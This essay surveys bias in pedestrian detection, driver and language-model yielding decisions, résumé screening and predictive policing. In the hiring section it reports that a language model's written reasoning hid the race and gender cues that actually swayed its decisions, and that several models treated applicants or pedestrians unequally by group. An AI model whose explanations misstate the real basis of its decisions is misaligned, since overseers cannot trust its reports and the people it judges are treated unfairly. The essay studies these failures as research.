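A self-driving car can disadvantage a pedestrian by failing to detect her, or by detecting her but not giving way. The detector usually learns from images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian, while a driving policy that imitates people learns from what drivers did. Prejudice is much more likely to affect whether a driver stops than whether an annotator draws a box, yet most published tests of fairness to pedestrians concern detection.

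### Skin tone and the fit of a box

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) reports one of the earliest tests. It used BDD100K, a large set of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers and Mechanical Turk workers labeled pedestrians as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned, using a scale that dermatologists designed to predict sunburn. People disagreed about small, distant figures, so the researchers kept only pedestrians whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people for testing.

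A detector draws its own box around each person it finds. Researchers then compare this box with the one a human annotator drew:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

When a detection counted only if the detector's box overlapped the person's true box by at least 0.75, eight detectors averaged 67.1 out of 100 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. When an overlap of 0.5 was enough, the averages were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box can mislead a car about where someone is, but that is a much less serious failure than not detecting them.

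Wilson and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap. Leaving out people who were partly hidden raised the scores but did not narrow the gap. Darkness did not explain it either, since a detector trained on BDD100K showed a similar gap in daylight. At night the detector did better on darker-skinned people, although the test images included only 15 of them.

The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones. A detector therefore has fewer examples of darker-skinned people to learn from, and training that minimises total error gives them less weight. When the researchers tripled the weight on darker-skinned people, the strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for them and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed by only about one point.

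The size of the gap is very uncertain. The researchers calculate that a score based on 100 people could be wrong by as much as 17 points. Confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. The researchers found a gap in the strict score for every detector, but they tested all of them on the same few hundred people.

### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

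A larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. It measured the miss rate, the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find, and counted a pedestrian as found if the detector's box and the labelled box had an overlap of at least 0.5. The press widely covered its finding about skin tone, but the revised version, *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025), reported a very different one.

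| Difference in miss rate, in percentage points | 2023 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Children minus adults | 19.67 | 20.14 |
| Women minus men | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Darker-skinned minus lighter-skinned | 7.52 | −0.44 |

These figures are differences between two percentages. In the 2023 version, for example, the detectors missed 46.57% of children and 26.91% of adults, so they missed children about 1.7 times as often. In the revised version, they missed 29.71% of darker-skinned people and 30.15% of lighter-skinned people, so the remaining gap of 0.44 percentage points favours darker-skinned people.

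The original skin-tone gap in the 2023 tables came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Each missed about 39% of darker-skinned people but only 8% and 11%, respectively, of lighter-skinned people. The other six detectors had an average gap of about 0.2 percentage points. The two large gaps are absent from the revised tables. In dry weather, for instance, YOLOX missed 3.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.2% of lighter-skinned people. This suggests something went wrong in the original tests of those two detectors.

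The skin-tone comparison uses the 3,513 pedestrians whom Wilson and colleagues had labelled for training, so the two studies are not independent. Their results are compatible, since both found almost no difference between skin tones when an overlap of 0.5 counted as a detection.

The evidence about children is much stronger. In the 2023 version, every detector missed children more often than adults in every dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to size, because the people the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes, as children do. They also removed up to 80% of the adults from the test to see whether the shortage of children had distorted the comparison, and the gap barely changed. They did not retrain the detectors for this check, so a shortage of children in the training images could still be part of the cause.

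The difference in detection between men and women is small overall but larger at night. In the 2023 version, the detectors missed about 20% of both sexes by day, but 40.1% of women and 36.6% of men after dark. The revised version again says that detectors tend to miss women in dim images. Height alone cannot explain this, because men and women differ in height just as much by day, when the detectors missed both at about the same rate.

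### Crowds, distance and straight elbows

Ordinary photographs make it hard to isolate the effect of skin tone, because people also differ in where they stand, what they wear and who is near them. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) showed in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* that this can change the results. They tested a newer type of detector on photographs with detailed skin-tone labels, and it generally did better on people with lighter skin. When they removed every image that contained people of different skin tones, the detector did better on people with darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections.

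To get around this problem, they used a driving simulator, where they could dress pedestrians with different skin tones in similar clothes. Skin tone and gender made little difference to detection. The detector consistently did worse on small bodies, although its confidence did not depend on body size when pedestrians were close to the car. The simulator had only one suitable figure for each skin tone, and its pedestrians showed little skin beyond their faces and hands, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of skin tone.

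A detector can also have large gaps that correspond to no known prejudice. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. On average, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride. They missed people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with bent ones, and people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. When something hid a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate rose by about 21 points. The posture gaps all ran in the same direction among people who appeared large in the picture, so size was not the cause.

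Scarce data cannot explain all of these results either. Three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors did worse on them than on those with bent elbows, perhaps because a bent arm gives a person a more distinctive outline. The posture gaps are several times as large as the overall gender gap in Li and colleagues' study, and presumably do not come from prejudice among the annotators.

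Some newer driving systems use models that answer questions about a scene, and these models can make mistakes about a person who has already come into view. *AutoTrust* (2024) compared such models on questions about what pedestrians were doing. General-purpose models were less accurate about people of colour. Results varied among the models built for driving, with one doing worst on Asian pedestrians and another doing poorly on white ones.

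### What a detection gap can reveal

Annotators for a pedestrian detector only have to mark where people are, and one who distrusts young men in hoods can still do that. Perceptive Automata's viewers had to judge what people intended, which left far more room for opinion. If a detector misses one group more often than another, the cause is more likely to be size, light, posture or a shortage of examples than the annotators' prejudice.

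Annotators can still pass on their oversights. An annotator working quickly through dim images may miss people in dark clothes, and a detector trained on those labels will learn to treat such people as background. The usual tests would not reveal this, because they count the detector's misses only among the people annotators marked.

Prejudice may also have affected which streets a company filmed, or how long its engineers tolerated a fault they knew about. In that case the company has behaved badly, but the detector is not imitating anyone's social judgment. An undetected child is in the same danger either way, but the remedy differs. A detector that often misses children needs better cameras, more pictures of children or a better design, and choosing less prejudiced annotators would help little. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, the detector that missed the fewest people overall also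 had the smallest gaps.

### Whom drivers stop for

The evidence of unequal treatment is better for human drivers. For *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) sent three Black and three white men to a marked crossing without signals in Portland, Oregon. The men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers. Each stepped up to the kerb, turned slightly towards the traffic and waited until a driver clearly gave way. Oregon law required drivers to stop only once someone had stepped into the road, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law.

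Over 88 crossings, an average of 2.02 cars passed the Black men before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for the white men. The Black men waited 32% longer, 9.79 seconds compared with 7.40. Goddard and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the first car stopped (48.8% of the Black men's crossings and 55.6% of the white men's). But at least two cars passed in 45.2% of the Black men's crossings, compared with 22.2% of the white men's. The researchers suggest that drivers may have been copying the car in front.

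Each group had only three men, so one man's manner could have affected the averages. Other research has found that drivers stop more readily for people who smile. But NITC, the American transport research institute that funded the study, reports that researchers have since replicated it elsewhere.

Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, filmed ordinary pedestrians instead of sending actors. They recorded 20,995 crossings and 3,124 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles in more than 1,000 hours of video from two junctions in Austin, Texas. They analysed yielding only where the law required drivers to give way. The strongest predictor of a driver failing to give way was the pedestrian crossing against the signal or outside the crossing. Men, Black people and people who looked homeless crossed in these ways more often, which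 could explain some of the difference in how drivers treated them.

Even in a statistical model that accounted for how pedestrians crossed, drivers were less likely to yield to those who were male, older, or Black or brown. Wolman (2025), in *Unyielding Bias*, an article for the university, reports that the disadvantage of people who looked homeless also remained after this adjustment. The paper's abstract is less clear about this. It lists visible signs of housing insecurity among the traits linked to lower yielding, but not among the additional predictors of drivers' behaviour.

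The camera study recorded real behaviour on a large scale, but it could not match pedestrians in every other respect, as the Portland experiment tried to. People who differ in skin tone may also differ in how fast they walk or whether they look at the driver. Students judged each person's skin tone and housing status by eye, and both junctions were on university property. Still, the two studies have different weaknesses and found racial differences in the same direction. Neither can show whether drivers disliked the people they passed, reacted automatically or failed to notice them.

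### How a car could learn the habit

Chandra Bhat, who led the Austin project, told Wolman that a driverless car trained on the footage would yield less to men, to people with darker skin and to people who look homeless. Whether this prediction comes true depends on how engineers build the car.

A self-driving car can treat pedestrians differently because of their appearance only if information about appearance reaches the part of the system that decides whether to stop. Some cars reduce each pedestrian to a position, a speed and the label "pedestrian" before deciding. A policy that receives only these facts cannot respond to skin tone directly, though it may respond to a proxy such as the district or the way someone crosses. A model that converts camera images directly into steering and braking can use anything about the person's appearance that the cameras capture.

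The network must also learn a fairly faint pattern. Suppose it was trained on the first driver to reach each man in Portland, and that the difference in how often those drivers stopped was real. Using the man's race would reduce the network's average log loss, a common measure of error in training, by only about a third of 1%. Using the car's speed and distance would probably reduce it far more. A network trained on a few hundred crossings might never learn to use race, but one trained on millions could.

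Turning the prediction into an action could then exaggerate the difference, as a fixed cut-off did in the police example. If engineers had the car do what most of those first drivers did, it would stop for white men, for whom 55.6% of drivers stopped, and drive past Black men, for whom 48.8% stopped. Inferring the drivers' goals with IRL would not reliably prevent this, because drivers who care less about a group and drivers who fail to notice its members could produce the same records.

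The choice of drivers also matters. In Austin, people driving commercial vehicles yielded more often than people driving their own cars, so a company that recorded only professional drivers might get a policy that yields more often, though not necessarily equally to all pedestrians.

A written rule could remove the driver's discretion. Goddard and colleagues suggest something similar for human drivers, pedestrian-activated signals that require them to stop. The law already required the Austin drivers to yield, but they did so unequally. Engineers can build a car to follow the rule every time, provided it detects the person waiting.

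### The closest available test

No published study appears to have tested whether a driving policy trained on recordings of human drivers gives way less often to some groups. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it tested general-purpose language models that had not been trained specifically on driving records. Some researchers want to use these models for driving decisions because they already have a good deal of common-sense knowledge.

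To test models that read text, the researchers wrote descriptions of 3,157 real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a detail such as the person's gender, religion or disability, asked whether the car should stop, and compared the answers with those for the same scene without the detail. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the description gave no gender, but only 61% when it described a woman. Another small model, Mistral, stopped slightly more often for women than for men. OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and its few significant differences were as small as half a percentage point.

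All the text models were less likely to stop for someone described as paralysed, and Qwen-3 stopped only 10% of the time. Earlier research that Goddard and colleagues cite found that drivers stopped more often for people carrying a cane, so the models do not seem to have copied this habit from drivers. The wording may be partly responsible, because a model given a description of a paralysed person about to walk across the road may predict that she will not step out.

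The researchers could not produce matching photographs of different people in the same scene, so they used a weaker test for models that process images. They asked each model to guess the pedestrian's characteristics and, separately, to decide whether the car should stop. They compared only scenes that the model had already labelled as showing a person who meant to cross and a car that needed to stop. In those scenes, Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of people it classified as having the fairest skin and none of those it classified as having the darkest. Another model, SPHINX, stopped for 20% of people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white.

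The first result resembles the bias of American drivers and the second is its opposite. The models were also inconsistent, usually choosing not to stop in scenes they had just labeled as requiring a stop. Most were small, and GPT-4o is an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a car that a company would put on the road today would behave. The study does show that a description of a person can affect a model's decision to stop. Models can also add such details unprompted. When the researchers asked one to describe the traffic for a driver, it mentioned pedestrians' gender 258 times.

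Researchers could directly test whether a driving policy copies human prejudice by training it on recordings of drivers who yield unequally to pedestrians of different skin colors. They would then place simulated pedestrians with the same clothes and movements but different skin colors at the same crossing, and compare how often the policy yields to each. They could also train a second policy on drivers who yielded equally, to check that any gap came from the drivers.

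Such a test could also separate detection from treatment more easily than a study of human drivers can, if the car records whom it detects. Researchers could then compare how often it stopped for the people it detected in each group. A model that goes straight from images to braking may keep no such record. Researchers would then have to vary the pedestrian's visibility and appearance separately to see which one changed the car's behaviour.

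## Hiring models

An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so developers train hiring software on something easier to record, such as whom recruiters interviewed or who received an offer. Some employers now use general-purpose language models instead, which were trained on text and ratings largely unrelated to any one firm's decisions. What a system learned to predict affects whose prejudice it could pick up, but doesn't determine whether it will treat applicants worse than recruiters do.

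### Amazon's abandoned tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known case, but it is hard to classify because Amazon never published what its models were supposed to predict. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drew on five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and places, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

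By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system treated men and women differently for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants shared, and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". The engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but could not be sure that the models wouldn't use other proxies for gender. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, in part because of the bias and in part because the models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

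The reported facts fit two explanations. The tool may have learned prejudice from recruiters' past decisions, as people often claim, but a shortage of women could have had the same effect without any prejudice among recruiters. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and the firm hires 10% of each. A model that predicts who was hired would not learn to penalise the word "women's", because men and women were hired at the same rate. A model that scores applicants by their resemblance to past recruits could penalise it, because nine recruits in ten were men and few of their résumés contain the word. If the recruiters had also turned women away unfairly, the first model would have learned to penalise the word too.

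Amazon also never published how large the penalty was, or whether women fared better or worse with the tool than with Amazon's recruiters. The company said recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

The main evidence against a simple "bias in, bias out" account is a field experiment that Cowgill ran at a large company hiring software engineers, reported in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020). The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from a four-year period. The label recorded whether the applicant received an offer, and applicants whom the screeners had never interviewed counted as failures. According to Rambachan and Roth's theorems, this label inherits the decision-makers' bias.

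The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged roughly 800 with at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of them, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the human screeners decided whether to interview the other half. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

The most informative applicants were the roughly 30% of the flagged group whom the screeners would have rejected. They passed their interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive by a crude measure, lines of code added and deleted. The algorithm increased the hiring of women, members of racial minorities, people from less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

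Cowgill explains this by the screeners' inconsistency. Suppose a screener repeatedly has to choose between a conventional applicant, who would pass the interview 30% of the time, and an unconventional one, who would pass 60% of the time. He prefers the conventional one, but his mood or the weather sometimes tips him the other way. If he picks the unconventional applicant in a share *q* of cases, the records will show these rates of offers:

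unconventional applicants: *q* × 0.6

conventional applicants: (1 − *q*) × 0.3

The algorithm picks whichever type has the higher rate, and does so every time.

| How often the screener picks the unconventional applicant | Offer rate, unconventional | Offer rate, conventional | Whom the algorithm picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | Always the conventional one |
| 25% of the time | 15% | 22.5% | Always the conventional one |
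| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Always the unconventional one |

When the screener picks unconventional applicants 40% of the time, his lapses act as a small experiment, which reveals that these applicants do well. At 25%, there are too few lapses to outweigh his preference, and the algorithm leaves unconventional applicants worse off than he did, because they lose the one-in-four chance his inconsistency gave them. The threshold between these outcomes is one third. The better the unconventional applicants are compared with their rivals, the lower this threshold is.

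The mechanism doesn't help applicants who are only as good as those the screener prefers. If both types would pass 60% of the time, the algorithm picks the unconventional applicant only if the screener already picked her more than half the time, which a screener biased against her doesn't do. The mechanism also fails if the interviewers are prejudiced enough. If they passed only 30% of unconventional applicants when 60% deserved to pass, the records would show no advantage for them, however erratic the screener was.

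Cowgill's result is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's theorems. Rambachan and Roth compare models trained on the records of more and less prejudiced people, while Cowgill compares a model with the people who produced its records. A model can inherit some of those people's bias and still be less biased than they are.

The hiring results are better supported than the explanation for them. Cowgill writes that the largest gains came from applicants whom screeners seldom chose but judged inconsistently, yet in the 2020 draft the section on the role of noise has a heading but no text. The experiment also only added interviews, so applicants whom the screeners liked but the algorithm would have rejected still had their usual chance. A company that replaced its screeners entirely with the algorithm might see a different mix of people.

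In Cowgill's model, an algorithm can mark people down for inexperience and still help inexperienced people, if the recruiters it replaces marked them down more. So the Amazon tool's penalty for the word "women's" doesn't show whether women would have done worse with the tool than with Amazon's recruiters. Either way, treating the word as a fault would be hard to defend.

### Predicting who would pass, and exploring

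A developer can avoid counting applicants as failures just because nobody interviewed them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) did this with 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company interviewed about one applicant in 20 and hired about one in ten of those.

The researchers' first model estimated the chance that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed her. The model learned only from interviewed applicants. It did not imitate the recruiters' choice of whom to interview, but it could still learn the prejudices of the managers who decided whom to hire. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the company's own hiring decisions as the standard.

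Their second model added a bonus for applicants it knew little about:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the estimate

If one applicant has an estimated chance of 30% with an uncertainty of two points, and another has 25% with an uncertainty of six, their scores are 33.9 and 36.8. The second applicant gets the interview, which gives the model more data about people like her. Computer scientists call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which relies on the data the model already has.

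Both models started with applications from 2016 and 2017, then chose among those from 2018 to early 2019. They picked as many people as the recruiters had.

| | Asian | White | Black or Hispanic | Estimated share the company would hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 58.2% | 28.5% | 13.3% | |
| Chosen by recruiters | 56.8% | 33.8% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Chosen by the first model | 55.5% | 40.2% | 4.2% | 32% |
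| Chosen by the exploring model | 42.6% | 33.0% | 24.3% | 27% |

The first model was much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but it cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The exploring model was nearly as good at finding them and more than doubled that share. It raised the share of Black interviewees from 4.9% to 15.6%. Both models chose more women than the recruiters did.

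Li and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the recruiters by predicting their choices. Among interviewed applicants, they compared those whom only one of the two models ranked in its top half. The company had hired 7.5% of those ranked there only by the imitating model and 16.7% of those ranked there only by the first model. Imitating these recruiters would have meant copying judgments that barely predicted whom the company would want to hire.

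The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the researchers had to assume that applicants the recruiters passed over would have done as well as similar applicants who got an interview. The estimates would be too high if recruiters had rejected people for good reasons missing from the data. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no such reasons. This may also be why the first model shows no sign of bias reversal, which depends on decision-makers knowing something useful that the records lack.

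The exploring model was tested in a simulation on old records, where it could learn only from applicants the recruiters had also interviewed. In real use, its bonuses would shrink as it learned about each kind of applicant, and the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees would stay high only if those interviewees did well. The bonus also rewards unfamiliar degrees and careers, so it is not a racial quota. When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the model, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

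### Language models as screeners

Employers that screen résumés with a general-purpose language model usually haven't trained it on their own hiring decisions. Researchers audit these models much as economists have long audited employers, by submitting the same résumé under different names.

In a 2024 University of Washington audit, three models ranked more than 550 real résumés under names associated with white and Black men and women. The models favoured the white-associated names 85% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how far ahead those names came out.

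In an early version of *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT to score each résumé from 0 to 100 instead of ranking the résumés. GPT scored women higher than white men with the same qualifications, but scored Black men lower. Averaging the scores of all Black applicants would have hidden this difference between Black women and Black men.

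The later version covers several models, all of which scored women higher than men, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the advantage was about 0.45 points out of 100. Whether such a small advantage matters depends on how many applicants score close to the cut-off. If 3% of applicants fall within each point around the cut-off, an extra 0.45 points will lift a little over 1% of applicants above it.

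Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps in favour of Black applicants in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés from IT workers and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to interview each person. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller open models. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination. When the prompt described the task plainly, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found.

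The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the three commercial models became 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to interview an applicant with a Black-associated name than one with a white-associated name. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. Models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Every gap that the added details produced favoured applicants with Black-associated names or women, including when the employer was General Motors or Palantir.

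The size of the gap was hard to predict. It disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason step by step before answering, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Some 2025 results do not favour Black applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared ratings for six combinations of race and gender with ratings for the same résumés without names. The gaps varied by model, résumé type and group, and one version of Gemini penalised only Black men applying for a job in human resources. This last result came from an exploratory test and was significant only before any correction for the number of comparisons.

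The paper reports some enormous effects, but they need careful interpretation. It measures them with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores within each group. That spread is very small when a model gives nearly everyone in a group the same score. If scores within each group typically vary by only half a point, a gap of one point out of 100 gives a *d* of 2, which most researchers would call huge.

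### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. The Washington researchers had models rank applicants against one another, An and colleagues had a model score them, and Karvonen and Marks asked for a decision on each one. The comparison group also varies. A model may rate every named applicant below a nameless one, so a "penalty" for Black men in one audit does not necessarily mean that the model rated them below white men.

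Context also matters, since Karvonen and Marks changed the results by changing the prompt but not the models or résumés. They suspected that language on Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds was responsible, but removing every such phrase hardly changed the gaps. They did not establish what else in the added details caused the gaps.

The models' later training is another possible cause. Developers train chatbots to avoid open prejudice against Black people and women, and a model may overcorrect when an applicant's name clearly signals their group. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that such models describe Black people favourably but respond negatively to an African American dialect. It is a guess, because Karvonen and Marks did not compare the same models before and after this training.

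Whatever the cause, a preference for Black applicants is unlikely to be copied from recruiters' habits. Li and colleagues cite a large study in which researchers sent fictitious applications to many companies and found discrimination against Black applicants. A model that favors Black applicants has not inherited that prejudice, though it still treats some people worse because of their group. The penalties for Black men in other audits could be inherited from human text, but the audits measure only what the models do, not where they learned it. All of these models are now old, so how easily the gaps changed matters more than their exact size.

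### Hidden reasons and a fix inside the model

A model can make biased hiring decisions without revealing the bias in its explanations. Karvonen and Marks tested this with Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. They found 63 résumés for which changing the race or gender suggested by the name changed the decision. In every case, the model's reasoning gave ordinary-sounding reasons and did not mention race or gender, so an employer has to compare decisions about matched applicants to find the bias.

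Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced names with membership of an alumni network, open models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige, but a correction aimed at race shrank the gap, which suggests that the models were using college as a proxy for race.

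That correction works on the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, *u*, that represents race. They adjusted the scale of this direction and set a neutral point, *b*, halfway between the two groups. Whenever the model processes a word, the correction moves its numbers, *v*, to the neutral point along that direction and leaves everything else alone:

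new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

Here *v* · *u* measures how far the numbers lean towards one group or the other. The researchers did the same for gender. In the open models they tested, this cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than one. Most models' performance fell only slightly. On a general test of knowledge, the worst affected model lost 3.7 points out of 100 and two others lost less than half a point.

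The correction is a form of normative specification, because engineers decide that race and gender should not affect the answer and enforce this inside the network instead of instructing the model to comply. It protects only the groups the engineers thought to include, and Karvonen and Marks did not test age, disability or any racial groups other than Black and white. Employers that use a commercial model over the internet normally can't apply the correction because they can't access the model's internal numbers.

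### Reviewers who follow the machine

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision, but this protects applicants only if that person would notice and reject biased advice. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which people received biased recommendations while reviewing applicants. The researchers concluded that the advice had changed reviewers' idea of a qualified candidate.

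The 90% in the headline doesn't by itself show how much the advice mattered, since reviewers might have chosen some of the same people without it. In a more encouraging result from the same article, participants who took an implicit association test beforehand were 13% more likely to choose candidates the AI disfavoured. The test did not change their associations, so it may simply have made them more alert.

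Cowgill's experiment measured deference more clearly, using the company's own screeners. When screeners did not know the algorithm's choices, they agreed with it on about 60% of the applicants it approved. When they knew, they agreed on about 85%. Applicants were assigned to the two groups at random, so the difference must come mainly from knowing the algorithm's choice.

Deferring was sensible in that case because the algorithm was better than the screeners. Their own ratings added nothing to predictions of who would pass once its score was accounted for. But nobody had told them how well the algorithm worked, so they might have deferred just as readily to a bad one.

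If a company trains its next system on the decisions of reviewers who deferred to the first, the labels will contain the first system's biases as well as the reviewers' own. Deference will also have made the reviewers more consistent, and in Cowgill's account an algorithm could correct reviewers because they were inconsistent.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent legal test of hiring software is still undecided. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

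In May 2025 the federal court in northern California gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join together in an age discrimination claim against Workday. Lawyers could then notify applicants, who could opt in, but the court did not decide whether anyone had suffered discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have since joined. Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026. That ruling did not decide whether the claims were true.

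The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group. The company argues that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people suing. If the judge breaks up the group, its members would have to sue one by one, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

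Bot Mutiny describes the three features at issue in the case. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday argues that the applicants' experiences differ too much for one trial because two different companies built the features, the features learned from different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. These differences also mean that the features could have different biases. One that learned from past hiring decisions could reproduce recruiters' prejudice in a way that one comparing skills with an advertisement might not.

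No court has yet decided whether any of the features discriminated, or whether Workday is liable for how employers used them. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

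## Policing models and suspicion

Some police forces use software to decide where to send patrols. The usual kind uses the places and times of past crimes in police records to predict where officers will record the next ones. It doesn't copy officers' hunches about who looks suspicious, and it holds no information about individuals. Prejudice can still affect the forecasts, because the records depend partly on where officers looked and which victims called them. Other systems judge people directly, for example by deciding whether a stranger on a doorstep is a reason to call the police.

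### Predicting what the police will record

PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of patrol software, published its method, which comes from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It divides a city into small squares and gives each one a score for the day:

score = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the square's usual daily rate of recorded crime, and the sum adds an amount for each past crime there. *t* is today, *tᵢ* is the day of crime *i*, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary adds 0.02 crimes a day to the forecast at first and half as much a week later. Police then patrol the squares with the highest scores.

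The formula contains nothing about race or the people who live in the square. But a street that nobody patrols and where nobody calls the police produces the same data as a street without crime.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested how much this matters. They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because they could use a national health survey to estimate drug use without police data. By that estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the areas outside them.

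Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second simulation, they assumed officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the squares it was already targeting. They concluded that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

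PredPol has said that it doesn't forecast drug crime or use arrest data. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by a human rights research group, Lum replied that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drugs because another measure of drug use existed. She argued, correctly, that any unevenly recorded data would cause the same problem, though the size of the problem depends on the crime. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so the police find most of it by looking. A burglary is much more likely to be recorded, even if no police were patrolling the street.

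### Eleven records and ten

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime, but by chance the police have 11 records from North and 10 from South. Each day the force sends its only patrol to the district with more records. The patrol records one crime there, and nobody records any in the other district.

| | Records from North | Records from South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
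| At the start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| After 10 days | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| After 30 days | 41 | 10 | 80% |
| After 100 days | 111 | 10 | 92% |

The gap grows every day, and each new record seems to confirm that North was the right place to go. Nobody in this example is prejudiced, but if the extra record had come from an officer who disliked people in North, the records would still lead to more patrols there long after he retired.

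In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a gentler rule, under which the patrol chooses a district at random, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there. They represented the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if he finds a crime.

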